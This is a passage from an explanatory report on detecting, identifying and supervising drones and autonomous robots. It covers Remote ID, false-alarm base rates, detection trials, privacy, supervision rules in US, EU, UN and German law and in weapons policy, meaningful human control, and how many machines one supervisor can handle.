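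Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface through which authorised users can retrieve registrations and flight permissions, according to GAO's record of progress. In March 2026 the FAA showed police at a conference how to see registration data for nearby drones, though this doesn't establish how many officers can now use the data on patrol. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part in the interface and has no direct access. GAO also recommended that the Department of Homeland Security plan an app for police, and still lists that recommendation as unfinished.

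### Is there an equivalent for ground robots?

Ground robots have no widely required equivalent of Remote ID. A robotaxi has a number plate, which a camera can read and police can look up. Several American states require pavement robots to display an identifying number and the owner's contact details. Someone standing next to a stalled robot can read these details, but a sensor across the street probably can't.

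Fleet telemetry could fill part of this gap. Some cities already make scooter companies share their vehicles' positions in a common format, the Mobility Data Specification, which now also covers delivery robots. A city that required the same of robot companies could compare the positions they reported with the robots its cameras found. But the city would have to recognise robots reliably on camera, and a privately owned robot outside any fleet would have no identity to match. The RAND paper on robot catastrophes proposes a status beacon for robots, but no country seems to require one.

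Indoors and on private land, the property owner often has the best records. A warehouse manager who knows the building has 40 robots can investigate a 41st. But a humanoid walking along a public road might belong to anyone, and its owner may have had no duty to register it.

### The base-rate problem

Even when a sensor is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false, because harmless objects vastly outnumber intruders. Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks a day, five of which are unauthorised drones. If it detects 99% of those drones and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and about five correct ones.

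- Of the five unauthorised drones, it flags 5 × 0.99 = 4.95.
- Of the 9,995 harmless objects, it flags 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95.

The system therefore raises about 105 alarms a day, and only one in 21 is real. If an operator takes ten minutes to check each alarm, the checks take more than 17 hours a day. Holland Michel cites FAA tests in which telling real drones from false alarms in cluttered places took "a high level of manpower".

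In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of tracks that are unauthorised drones, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Here *b* is only 0.0005. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one harmless object in 2,000.

Requiring a second, independent sensor of the same accuracy to agree cuts false alarms from 100 a day to one, but the system then misses an unauthorised drone about once every ten days instead of once every 20.

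| Arrangement | Unauthorised drones flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.95 | 100 | 4.7% |
| Two independent sensors | 4.90 | 1 | 83% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 4.90 | 20 | 20% |
| Two independent sensors, with 50 lawful drones that the system can't match to an identity | 4.90 | 50 | 9% |

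The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a large bird that confuses a radar may also confuse a camera.

The errors in the last row come from matching. Suppose 500 of the harmless tracks are lawful drones, and the system fails to match 10% of them because they are exempt or because no receiver picked up their messages. Both sensors correctly classify these 50 objects as drones, so a third sensor wouldn't prevent the false alarms. More complete records and more receivers would reduce these alarms. Matching can't reduce false alarms from birds, because birds don't send Remote ID.

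The same equipment's alarms are correct much more often where unauthorised drones are common. If 500 of the 10,000 tracks were unauthorised drones, the single sensor would raise 495 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be correct. Closing the airspace around a stadium has a similar effect, because almost any drone there is then unauthorised. An alarm there is therefore much stronger evidence of an unauthorised drone than the same alarm above a suburb where many hobbyists fly.

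### What official trials have found

In the largest set of airport trials that the FAA has described publicly, its researchers made 14,772 flights at five American airports, using 42 drones and five flight patterns. They evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them (Lyons and Patterson, 2024, *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*).

The presentation's 62% "success rate" for detection is the share of technologies that completed the programme, not the share of drones detected. Thirteen of the 21 technologies would give that figure. Six vendors dropped out during testing, mainly because of radio-frequency problems and poor performance. A system could have finished the programme and still missed many drones. The presentation doesn't give detection or false alarm rates, but nearly 15,000 flights should be enough to estimate both, and publishing those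 rates would be very useful.

The FAA has also tested equipment away from airports. In 2025 it chose sites in Alaska, Cape May in New Jersey, and the New Mexico desert, the last for its hot, dry climate (FAA, 2025). The Cape May test used about 100 off-the-shelf drones weighing from less than a pound to nearly 1,320 pounds (600 kg), according to ABC17 News. The equipment included Remote ID receivers, microphones and radar. These tests could show how much a machine's size affects detection in practice, but the FAA's announcements describe plans, not results. *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (Chen, 2026) describes later trials that the TSA led at a Florida air base in July 2026.

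European work has concentrated on making tests comparable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has a site for counter-drone experiments at Geel in Belgium. The EU-funded COURAGEOUS project developed a standard method for testing detection, tracking and identification, and tried it out in Belgium, Greece and Spain. Measuring the three separately is useful because a system may detect a drone for a moment and then lose it, or follow it for minutes without identifying it. The organisers have not published scores for individual products, so the method is more useful for designing tests than for judging how well current systems work.

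### Monitoring real intruders

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Enforcement* (2024) reports what federal teams found when they monitored airspace that the FAA had temporarily closed at three Super Bowls from 2019 to 2021.

| Super Bowl | Drones detected in closed airspace | FAA investigations | FAA legal enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2019 | 47 | 21 | 21 |
| Miami, 2020 | 96 | 82 | 38 |
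| Tampa, 2021 | 93 | 41 | 25 |
| Total | 236 | 144 | 84 |

There were about 36% as many enforcement actions as detections. This shows that monitoring can lead investigators to a person, at least when federal agencies concentrate on one event. According to Holland Michel, in 2019 the team could usually find the pilot and ask them to stop.

The figures don't show how many drones the teams missed, because nobody knows how many flew. Detections doubled after Atlanta, but the FAA attributes this to more and longer closures, better equipment and better reporting. Another exercise, at Philadelphia's football stadium in late 2019, detected no drones because bad weather had kept them on the ground. The FAA concluded from this work that no single technology it knew of could ensure a high probability of detection.

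Ukraine uses a much larger network of acoustic sensors to listen for Russian attack drones. In 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, said the network had almost 10,000 sensors, which cost $400 to $500 each. That is about $4 million to $5 million in total. He also said that in one attack Ukrainian gun crews had shot down 80 of 84 drones with the network's help.

This is impressive, but it comes from a general's account of one attack, not a controlled test. It also counts drones shot down, which depends on the gun crews and other sensors as well as the microphones. No public figure seems to exist for the network's false alarms.

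Conditions in Ukraine also suit this kind of monitoring. The attack drones are several metres long and have loud petrol engines, and few harmless aircraft make a similar sound because Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights. If 10,000 sensors were spread evenly over the country, they would be nearly 8 km apart. That is far too sparse to catch a small electric drone, which microphones in the parcel-delivery experiment could reliably detect only up to about 100 m away. The network is therefore good evidence that a country can monitor large, noisy drones cheaply, but not that it could find a parcel drone over a busy city in peacetime.

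Vendors' claims deserve more caution than any of these results. A company can choose the drone, the weather and the site, then advertise the longest range it achieved. In a survey of 23 operators of airports, ports, prisons and other sites by DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment, 70% said that gaps in detection were a barrier, according to AVweb's *Report Details Counter-UAS Readiness Gaps* (2026). That is only about 16 respondents, and DroneShield benefits if customers think they need better detection.

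### Coverage, cost and legal limits

A broadcast is useful only if a receiver is near enough to pick it up, and estimates of the range vary widely. According to McNabb's summary of the ASSURE study, reception is reliable within one mile (1.6 km) and almost absent beyond ten miles (16 km). A receiver manufacturer told ASSURE that the range was about 5.6 km in towns and 13 km in the countryside.

The difference has a large effect on cost. Covering 780 km², roughly the land area of New York City, without gaps would take at least 116 receivers with a range of 1.6 km, but only about ten with a range of 5.6 km. At the shorter range, the contiguous United States would need more than a million. These are minimum figures, since buildings and hills block signals. ASSURE found that the United States has no consolidated network of receivers, so in many places a drone could broadcast correctly without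 anyone recording it.

The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet, which would have avoided much of this problem. It dropped the idea after public opposition and technical difficulties. GAO notes that the agency still wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, but has not set clear roles or milestones for achieving this.

Mobile phone networks could make wide-area monitoring cheaper. Thomä and colleagues propose using phone masts as a radar network, which would need only minor additions to operators' existing equipment. Each mast would have a shorter range than a dedicated radar, but there would be many more masts. Tao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures*, show equipment of this kind at an airport in Yunnan and along a sea route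 in Zhejiang, China. These installations show that the idea is practical, but not how often the monitoring would be wrong above a crowded city.

The law also limits monitoring. Some radio receivers record communications between a drone and its controller, which may break American laws against intercepting messages. The FAA told Congress in 2024 that these laws restricted its own use of detection equipment outside a special airport programme. Radar, cameras and microphones raise fewer such problems. The law restricts disabling a drone even more tightly. In August 2024 only four federal departments expressly had the power to do so, and airport owners did not. GAO had asked Congress in March 2024 to consider changing the law for airports, and in December 2025 Congress extended some counter-drone powers to trained state and local police.

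Airports also have no agreed standard for what to buy. An FAA advisory committee recommended minimum performance standards and a regularly updated list of approved technologies, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report*.

### The privacy objection

Some drone pilots object to Remote ID because it reveals where they are standing to anyone nearby, which could expose a lone pilot to harassment. Pilots have to reveal their position for the whole flight even if they are doing nothing wrong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and privacy, and says that regulators have not yet adopted a standard form of Remote ID that protects both.

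An American drone racer challenged the rule in court, arguing that it amounted to a warrantless search. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*, reasoning that pilots generally fly in the open and can't expect their location to be private while flying. The judges said a future case could still challenge how the government uses the data, for instance if it kept records of every flight for years.

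The wider civil-liberties objection is that a network that watches a whole city for machines also records everyone who lives there, including people who have nothing to do with drones. Officials may later use those records for other purposes. Baltimore's police recorded residents on this scale in 2020, when they had aircraft photograph most of the city during the day and kept the images for 45 days. Each person was only a dot, but analysts could follow the dots from place to place. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that using these records without a warrant was unconstitutional, because people's movements could reveal who they were.

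Operators can limit how much monitoring intrudes on privacy. A radar pointed at the sky mostly records birds and aircraft. A network can delete any track that matches a known identity within minutes, and keep cameras switched off until another sensor finds something. Thomä and colleagues suggest that sensing with phone masts alone may also ease privacy concerns, because it doesn't use data from customers' phones. These safeguards work only if the operator follows them, so an outside body would need to check what data the network stores and who searches it.

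The replies are convincing for an airport or a power station, where the area is small and few people have reason to be there. They are much weaker for robots on a street. To find a humanoid among pedestrians, a system would have to examine everyone closely enough to tell whether they were human, and a radar that can do this might also detect a person's limp. False alarms would also be a problem, because almost everyone on the street is human. In a crowd of 10,000, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 people as possible robots.

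## What human supervision do laws and standards require?

The law can set out in advance who must supervise a machine, which helps because a radar track or registry entry can't show whether anyone is watching it. The requirements vary widely. In the United States, a two-kilogram drone surveying a roof needs a certificated pilot who can see it, while a driverless minibus in Germany needs only a person who can approve a manoeuvre or switch it off from a distance.

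### One pilot, one drone

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). A certificated remote pilot is responsible for each flight. Someone without a certificate may fly the drone only if that pilot can take over immediately.

The pilot, or a visual observer working with the pilot, must watch the drone for the whole flight. The person watching may wear glasses but may not rely on binoculars or a video screen. That person must know where the drone is and which way it is heading, look out for other aircraft, and check that the drone isn't endangering anyone.

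The rule sets no maximum distance, but eyesight limits how far away the drone can be. A person with normal vision can resolve about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. A drone 35 cm wide spans that angle at about 1.2 km, where it is at best a dot. If a pilot needs five times that angle to tell which way the drone is pointing, the limit is about 240 m.

Under Part 107, a person may fly or observe only one drone at a time. The drone may follow a stored route while the pilot watches, provided the pilot can redirect it, which puts the human on the loop. The pilot must also ensure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard if control fails for any reason. Many drones return to their take-off point when the link drops, which may be enough over an open field but not if there is a crane in the drone's path.

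The FAA can waive both the line-of-sight rule and the one-drone limit. Drone light show companies use waivers to fly hundreds of drones under one pilot. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, contrasts these individual waivers with the routine permission the FAA now wants to introduce for BVLOS flights.

The FAA has a separate waiver power under a 2024 law. In November 2026 it used this power to let the company Skyways fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). The announcement called the approval the first of its kind. The approval covers one company's aircraft on one route, so it does little to help other operators who want to fly out of sight.

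### The proposed Part 108

The FAA published Part 108, its proposed rule for routine drone flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), on 7 August 2025. By law it had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. AVweb reported that the rule had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July and was still there a few days before the deadline. The proposal drew over 3,000 public comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), so the final text may differ.

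Part 108 would replace the remote pilot with two roles. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, responsible for safety, security and staff training across the operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the lawyer Nilsson (2025) describes this as shifting responsibility from the individual pilot to the company.

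The FAA argued against requiring certificates for flight coordinators because these drones would mostly fly themselves. A coordinator would give high-level commands through a simplified interface instead of steering. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the FAA as saying that "certification is not consistent with the envisioned UAS", meaning the unmanned aircraft covered by the proposal. Pilot certification tests skills that a coordinator would rarely use, and without manual controls even a skilled pilot couldn't use them in an emergency. But a coordinator still has to recognise when the automation is failing, and the company's own training is more important if no certificate is required.

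Some drone pilots want to keep a pilot in charge. A commentary in DroneXL (2025) asked the FAA to add a category for low-risk flights, such as mapping, flown by hand or along simple pre-programmed routes under a certificated pilot. The commentary calls this "human in the loop", although a pilot watching a drone follow a stored route is on the loop by the stricter definition. Its main objection is that the proposal assumes full autonomy for jobs pilots already do without it.

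The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to Nilsson, a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would consider, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once.

The number of drones one person can safely supervise could depend far more on emergencies than on normal conditions. Suppose a coordinator can comfortably watch 20 drones in good weather, but needs a minute to choose a landing place for each one when a storm approaches. If the storm is five minutes away, the coordinator can bring down only five drones, so the safe number is five unless the others can choose landing places by themselves.

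Operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, have procedures for when they lose contact with a drone, and report losses of control or communication to the FAA. For each flight, they would also record the flight path, the aircraft's registration number and the names of the staff assigned to it. An investigator who had identified a drone could use these records to find out who was supposed to be overseeing it.

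The FAA would issue permits quickly for lower-risk operations. Operators with larger fleets or heavier, faster aircraft would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review and a formal safety management system. Drones could take off only from designated places with controlled access. Unlike Part 107, the proposal would therefore regulate the organisation operating the drone more closely than the person watching it.

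### European drone categories

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk, and makes no distinction between hobbyists and companies.

| Category | Typical flight | Permission needed | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Drone under 25 kg, below 120 m and in sight | None before each flight | A remote pilot |
| Specific | Flight out of sight, or one that breaks another limit of the open category | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment | A remote pilot, or people who share the pilot's duties in an autonomous operation |
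| Certified | Carrying passengers or dangerous cargo, or flying a large drone over crowds | Certificates for the drone and the operator | A licensed remote pilot, where the rules require one |

In the open category, the pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the pilot flies through video goggles with an observer alongside or the drone follows its pilot at close range. The pilot must also be able to keep control of the drone unless the link fails. This rules out autonomous operation, in which the pilot cannot intervene. If the link fails, several classes of drone sold for this category must restore it or end the flight in a predictable way that reduces the danger to others.

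In the more flexible specific category, the operator assesses the risks of a planned flight, and the national aviation authority decides whether the precautions are good enough. It can set conditions on how far the drone may fly, how many drones one pilot may handle and what must happen if the link fails. Operators don't need to apply individually if they declare that they will follow one of a few standard scenarios.

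This category allows autonomous operation. The operator need not name a remote pilot for the flight, but must allocate the pilot's duties for every phase. European law therefore allows a drone that nobody can redirect, if an organisation has planned for this and an authority has agreed. This is more permissive than Part 108, which would still require a coordinator who can intervene.

### Autonomous machinery

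The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, including warehouse robots and probably pavement delivery robots. It excludes aircraft, motor vehicles that come under EU type-approval law, and machines specially designed for military or police use. The Regulation would still cover an ordinary patrol robot bought by a police force, because the robot wasn't specially designed for police use. Anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so the Regulation also applies to companies that make their own robots.

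Under this law, an autonomous mobile machine is one that can perform all its essential safety functions within its working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". Its supervisor uses what the Regulation calls a **supervisory function**, a device for monitoring the machine remotely, receiving alerts and giving a limited set of orders. This monitoring is not permanent, so the law allows for times when the supervisor is not watching.

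Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the supervisory function must do "where relevant".

- *Inform.* The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention.
- *Limit the orders.* The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
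- *Require a view.* The orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
- *Prevent operation without it.* If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

When the grocery robot gets stuck behind a van, its supervisor receives an alert, checks the cameras and either restarts the robot or moves it out of people's way. Steering it round the van to finish the delivery looks more like remote control. Under the Regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is a driver, and separate requirements apply. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or sends a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A robot that drives itself but sometimes needs remote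 control would presumably have to meet both sets of requirements.

Under the third requirement, certain orders, including the order to stop, should work only when the supervisor has a view of the machine. Taken literally, this means a supervisor whose video has frozen should not be able to stop the machine. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of restarts, which are much more dangerous without a view.

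The robot's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders, so immediate safety should not depend on the supervisor. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people, animals and other obstacles, or do both. If its sensors can detect a child in its way, it should therefore not drive into the child when a supervisor tells it to start.

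The fourth requirement comes closer than any other rule here to a technical ban on unattended machines. But it only requires the supervisory function to be active, so a working screen in front of an empty chair could satisfy the wording. The section doesn't mention what an autonomous machine must do when its link drops. The natural reading is that the supervisory function is then no longer active, so the machine must stop. Engineers would still have to choose how long to wait. With a ten-second limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 10 m before stopping.

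These sections do not limit how many machines one person may supervise. The need for a complete and accurate view of each machine might limit the number indirectly, since a person can follow only a few screens at once. The Regulation mainly governs how manufacturers design machines, and member states remain free to make rules protecting people when the machines are in use. National law may therefore determine whether an employer has to keep a trained person at the screen.

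### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

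The Act also requires a design that helps the overseer stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who can see a problem developing but needs a manager's permission to stop the robot would be a poor choice.

Article 14 bases the amount of oversight on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't set a number of machines per person or require anyone to watch continuously. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers everything from recruitment software to surgical equipment, but it gives a robot company little guidance on staffing.

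The Act, as first written, would class a machine as high-risk if it used AI for a safety function and EU product law required an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for certain machines that use self-evolving, machine-learning systems to perform safety functions. A delivery robot that brakes when such a system recognises a pedestrian could therefore be high-risk, but one that uses a neural network only to choose its route and brakes with a conventional laser scanner probably would not be.

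A robot can also be high-risk because of how it is used. For example, some systems that identify people remotely by their faces are high-risk, and in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, including most drones, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new vehicle and aviation rules. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

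None of these duties is in force yet. The Act originally applied them to high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Machinery was disputed in the negotiations because manufacturers objected to following two overlapping laws. Under the compromise negotiators reached in May 2026, the AI Act would no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission would instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The consolidated Regulation of 29 May 2026 predates any such additions, so section 3.2.4 is the more concrete requirement for a mobile robot for now. The duty to give a supervisor proper training and authority may depend on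 what the Commission writes.

### Cars with and without a driver

UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in many countries but not the United States, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. A driver must stay in the driving seat with the belt fastened. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to take over, so the car checks for signs of this, such as blinking or head movements.

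When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins slowing to a stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, it travels about 360 m in that time. Each driver supervises only one car and does so from inside it, so no remote link is needed.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation that also covers vehicles with no driver on board. It relies heavily on manufacturers, who would have to present evidence that their vehicles are safe, run a safety management system and monitor the vehicles after selling them.

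Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Its road traffic act requires a **technical supervisor**, a person who can remotely deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way round it is across a solid white line. The vehicle may not break the traffic rule on its own initiative, so it goes through the following steps.

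1. It brings itself to a minimal risk condition, normally by stopping safely with its hazard lights on.
2. It suggests a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre or leaves the vehicle where it is.
4. The vehicle carries out an approved manoeuvre only if doing so would not endanger anyone.

This is remote assistance with a human in the loop for one decision. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle for the rest of the trip. The vehicle must signal in good time when it needs a decision, and the supervisor must deactivate the vehicle if it signals that deactivation is necessary. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. The vehicle's owner must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. The act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

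Koopman worried about cars that misinterpret a situation without detecting the error. Such a car would send no request, and the supervisor would have no specific duty to check on it.

California puts more emphasis on monitoring. Its rules for testing cars without a driver require a two-way link between the car and a remote operator, and the manufacturer must continuously monitor the link and the car's status. Software can do much of this monitoring, so the rules don't require one person to watch each car. The car must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if something fails.

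Rules California approved in April 2026 set separate training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. They also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, so a police officer beside a stalled robotaxi can quickly reach a person.

California doesn't set a ratio either. If all the nearly 3,900 vehicles that Waymo recalled in 2026 were on the road at once, each of the roughly 70 remote agents on duty would have about 56. The true figure is lower, because Waymo operates in several states and never has its whole fleet out at once. A limit of one machine per person, like the one in Part 107, would still rule out supervision on this scale.

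### Humanoid robots

None of these laws has a separate category for humanoids. In Europe, a humanoid sold for factory work will normally come under the Machinery Regulation. The details of safe design usually come from technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. EU law presumes that a machine that meets officially recognised standards also meets the legal requirements they cover, which gives companies a strong incentive to use them.

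The two best-known international standards for robot safety are ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and had a major revision in 2025, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Neither was written mainly for robots that must balance on two legs. This matters most when a supervisor presses the stop button. Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm safer because its brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody.

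If a rigid humanoid 1.7 m tall, with its weight spread evenly from head to foot, toppled about its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. This speed is the square root of 3*gh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the robot's height. A real humanoid would bend and might slow its fall, but the blow could still be serious. A safer procedure might keep the motors powered for a few seconds while the robot crouches or sits down. However, this relies on the motors and their software, which may be the reason for the stop.

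ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In 2025 a study group at IEEE, the engineering association, recommended further work on classifying humanoid robots, measuring their stability and making them safe around people. No international safety standard specifically for humanoids seems to have been published yet.

The draft ISO standard concerns physical stability in workplaces. Even when finished, it may not settle who must watch a humanoid walking down a public street, or how many humanoids one person may supervise. For now, a manufacturer has to combine general machinery law, standards for other kinds of robot and its own risk assessment.

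### Weapons

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack, and a commander can exercise judgment beforehand, when deciding where and for how long to use the weapon. If the weapon can't keep to the intended time, area and other limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised defensive systems. The directive doesn't specify how many weapons one operator may supervise.

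No international treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and an expert group had a mandate to develop the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few opposed countries can block a binding text. The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, has passed resolutions supporting further talks, and the Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control. Many governments favour banning some systems and regulating others, but they disagree about how much human control to require and whether the rules should be binding.

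### Where the law requires someone to watch

The strictest duty to watch applies to some of the smallest machines. A drone pilot flying within sight must watch one small aircraft for the whole flight, while the supervisor of a driverless bus can wait for an alert from the vehicle. Regulators accept this partly because larger machines undergo more testing and belong to organisations that regulators can inspect. A larger machine can therefore operate lawfully with nobody watching it at a given moment, if a supervisor is available or an organisation has permission to run it that way.

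| Regime | Main demand | Machines per person | If the link or supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drones, Part 107 | Continuous watching | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The drone must pose no undue hazard |
| US drones, proposed Part 108 | Ability to intervene | As many as the coordinator can safely manage, including in an emergency | The operator follows its lost-contact procedures and reports the loss |
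| EU drones, open category | Continuous watching, with limited exceptions | No general figure | Several classes of drone must recover the link or end the flight predictably |
| EU drones, autonomous operation in the specific category | A responsible organisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation |
| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines | Ability to intervene | No figure | The machine must not operate without an active supervisory function |
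| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to intervene | No figure | No specific rule for a lost link |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Ability to intervene from the driving seat | One car | The car slows to a stop |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Ability to intervene when the vehicle signals | No figure | The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition |
| California, testing without a driver | Ability to intervene, with continuous monitoring by the company | No figure | The car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |
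| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force, which may come before the attack | No figure | The weapon ends the engagement or gets operator input if it can't keep to its limits |

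## Can a human supervisor keep control in practice?

A law that requires a supervisor can't guarantee that the person at the screen is able to prevent anything. When the grocery robot stops behind the van and requests permission to use the road, its supervisor needs a clear view of the traffic, enough time to look, and a command that the robot will carry out. Somebody must also be accountable for the decision, or nobody has much reason to make it carefully.

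A supervisor can usually handle a single request from one slow robot. Supervisors are much more likely to lose control when a fast machine fails without warning, as a test car did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, or when many machines request help at once, as robotaxis did in San Francisco in 2025.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack both the information and the options to change what happens. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the two philosophers wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

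**Tracking** means that the machine's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the machine would do if circumstances were different. Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to give way to wheelchair users. The robot tracks this reason if it would stop whenever a wheelchair user was in its path and would otherwise drive on. If its software has instead learned to recognise large spoked wheels, the robot will still stop for most wheelchair users, and the company will see nothing wrong. But it would also stop for a parked bicycle, and might drive at someone in a powered chair with small wheels. The paper describes a real image program with this fault, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

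**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or operates the machine understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the robot's engineers know about the spoked wheels but assume supervisors will catch any mistakes. The supervisors accept this job but believe the robot recognises every wheelchair. Nobody in the company then meets both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

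On this account, control doesn't require anyone to watch the machine. The philosophers suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful control if planners gave it a separate lane. Control also doesn't make a machine's actions good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control it.

The definition does not specify whose reasons count, or over what period. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a distinction between immediate reasons, such as an intention to brake now, and more distant ones. A machine can follow the immediate reasons and still fail the distant ones. If an operator tells a robot to wait and it waits on a tram line, it has obeyed the instruction but defeated the company's wider aim of keeping the street clear.

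Researchers are also trying to measure this kind of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they feel with measurements of their behaviour in partly automated cars. Both measures are useful because a driver may still feel in control after she has stopped monitoring the car.

### How many machines can one person handle?

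An upper limit on fan-out comes from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends on it. A robot's full cycle lasts for the sum of the two, and the supervisor is busy with that robot only during the interaction. The number of robots that fit into one cycle is therefore

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

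If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can handle at most 11 robots. To reach 11, each robot would have to need help just as the supervisor finished with the previous one.

In practice, some robots call at the same time and have to queue, while at other times none call and the supervisor sits idle. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution) and the robots call independently of one another.

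| Robots per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts | Average number of robots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds | 0.6 |
| 8 | 66% | 1 minute 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 2.6 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 9 minutes | 10 |

With 11 robots, the average wait for help is twice as long as the help itself. To keep the average wait below 30 seconds, a company could give each supervisor at most five robots, less than half the theoretical limit.

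Even these figures are too high, because a supervisor who turns to a new robot first has to work out what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled one person supervising several drones and included the time drones lose waiting in a queue and waiting for the operator to understand the situation. This lowered their estimate of how many drones the person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of events. A 67% cut would reduce the 11 robots to three or four.

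### Why people stop watching

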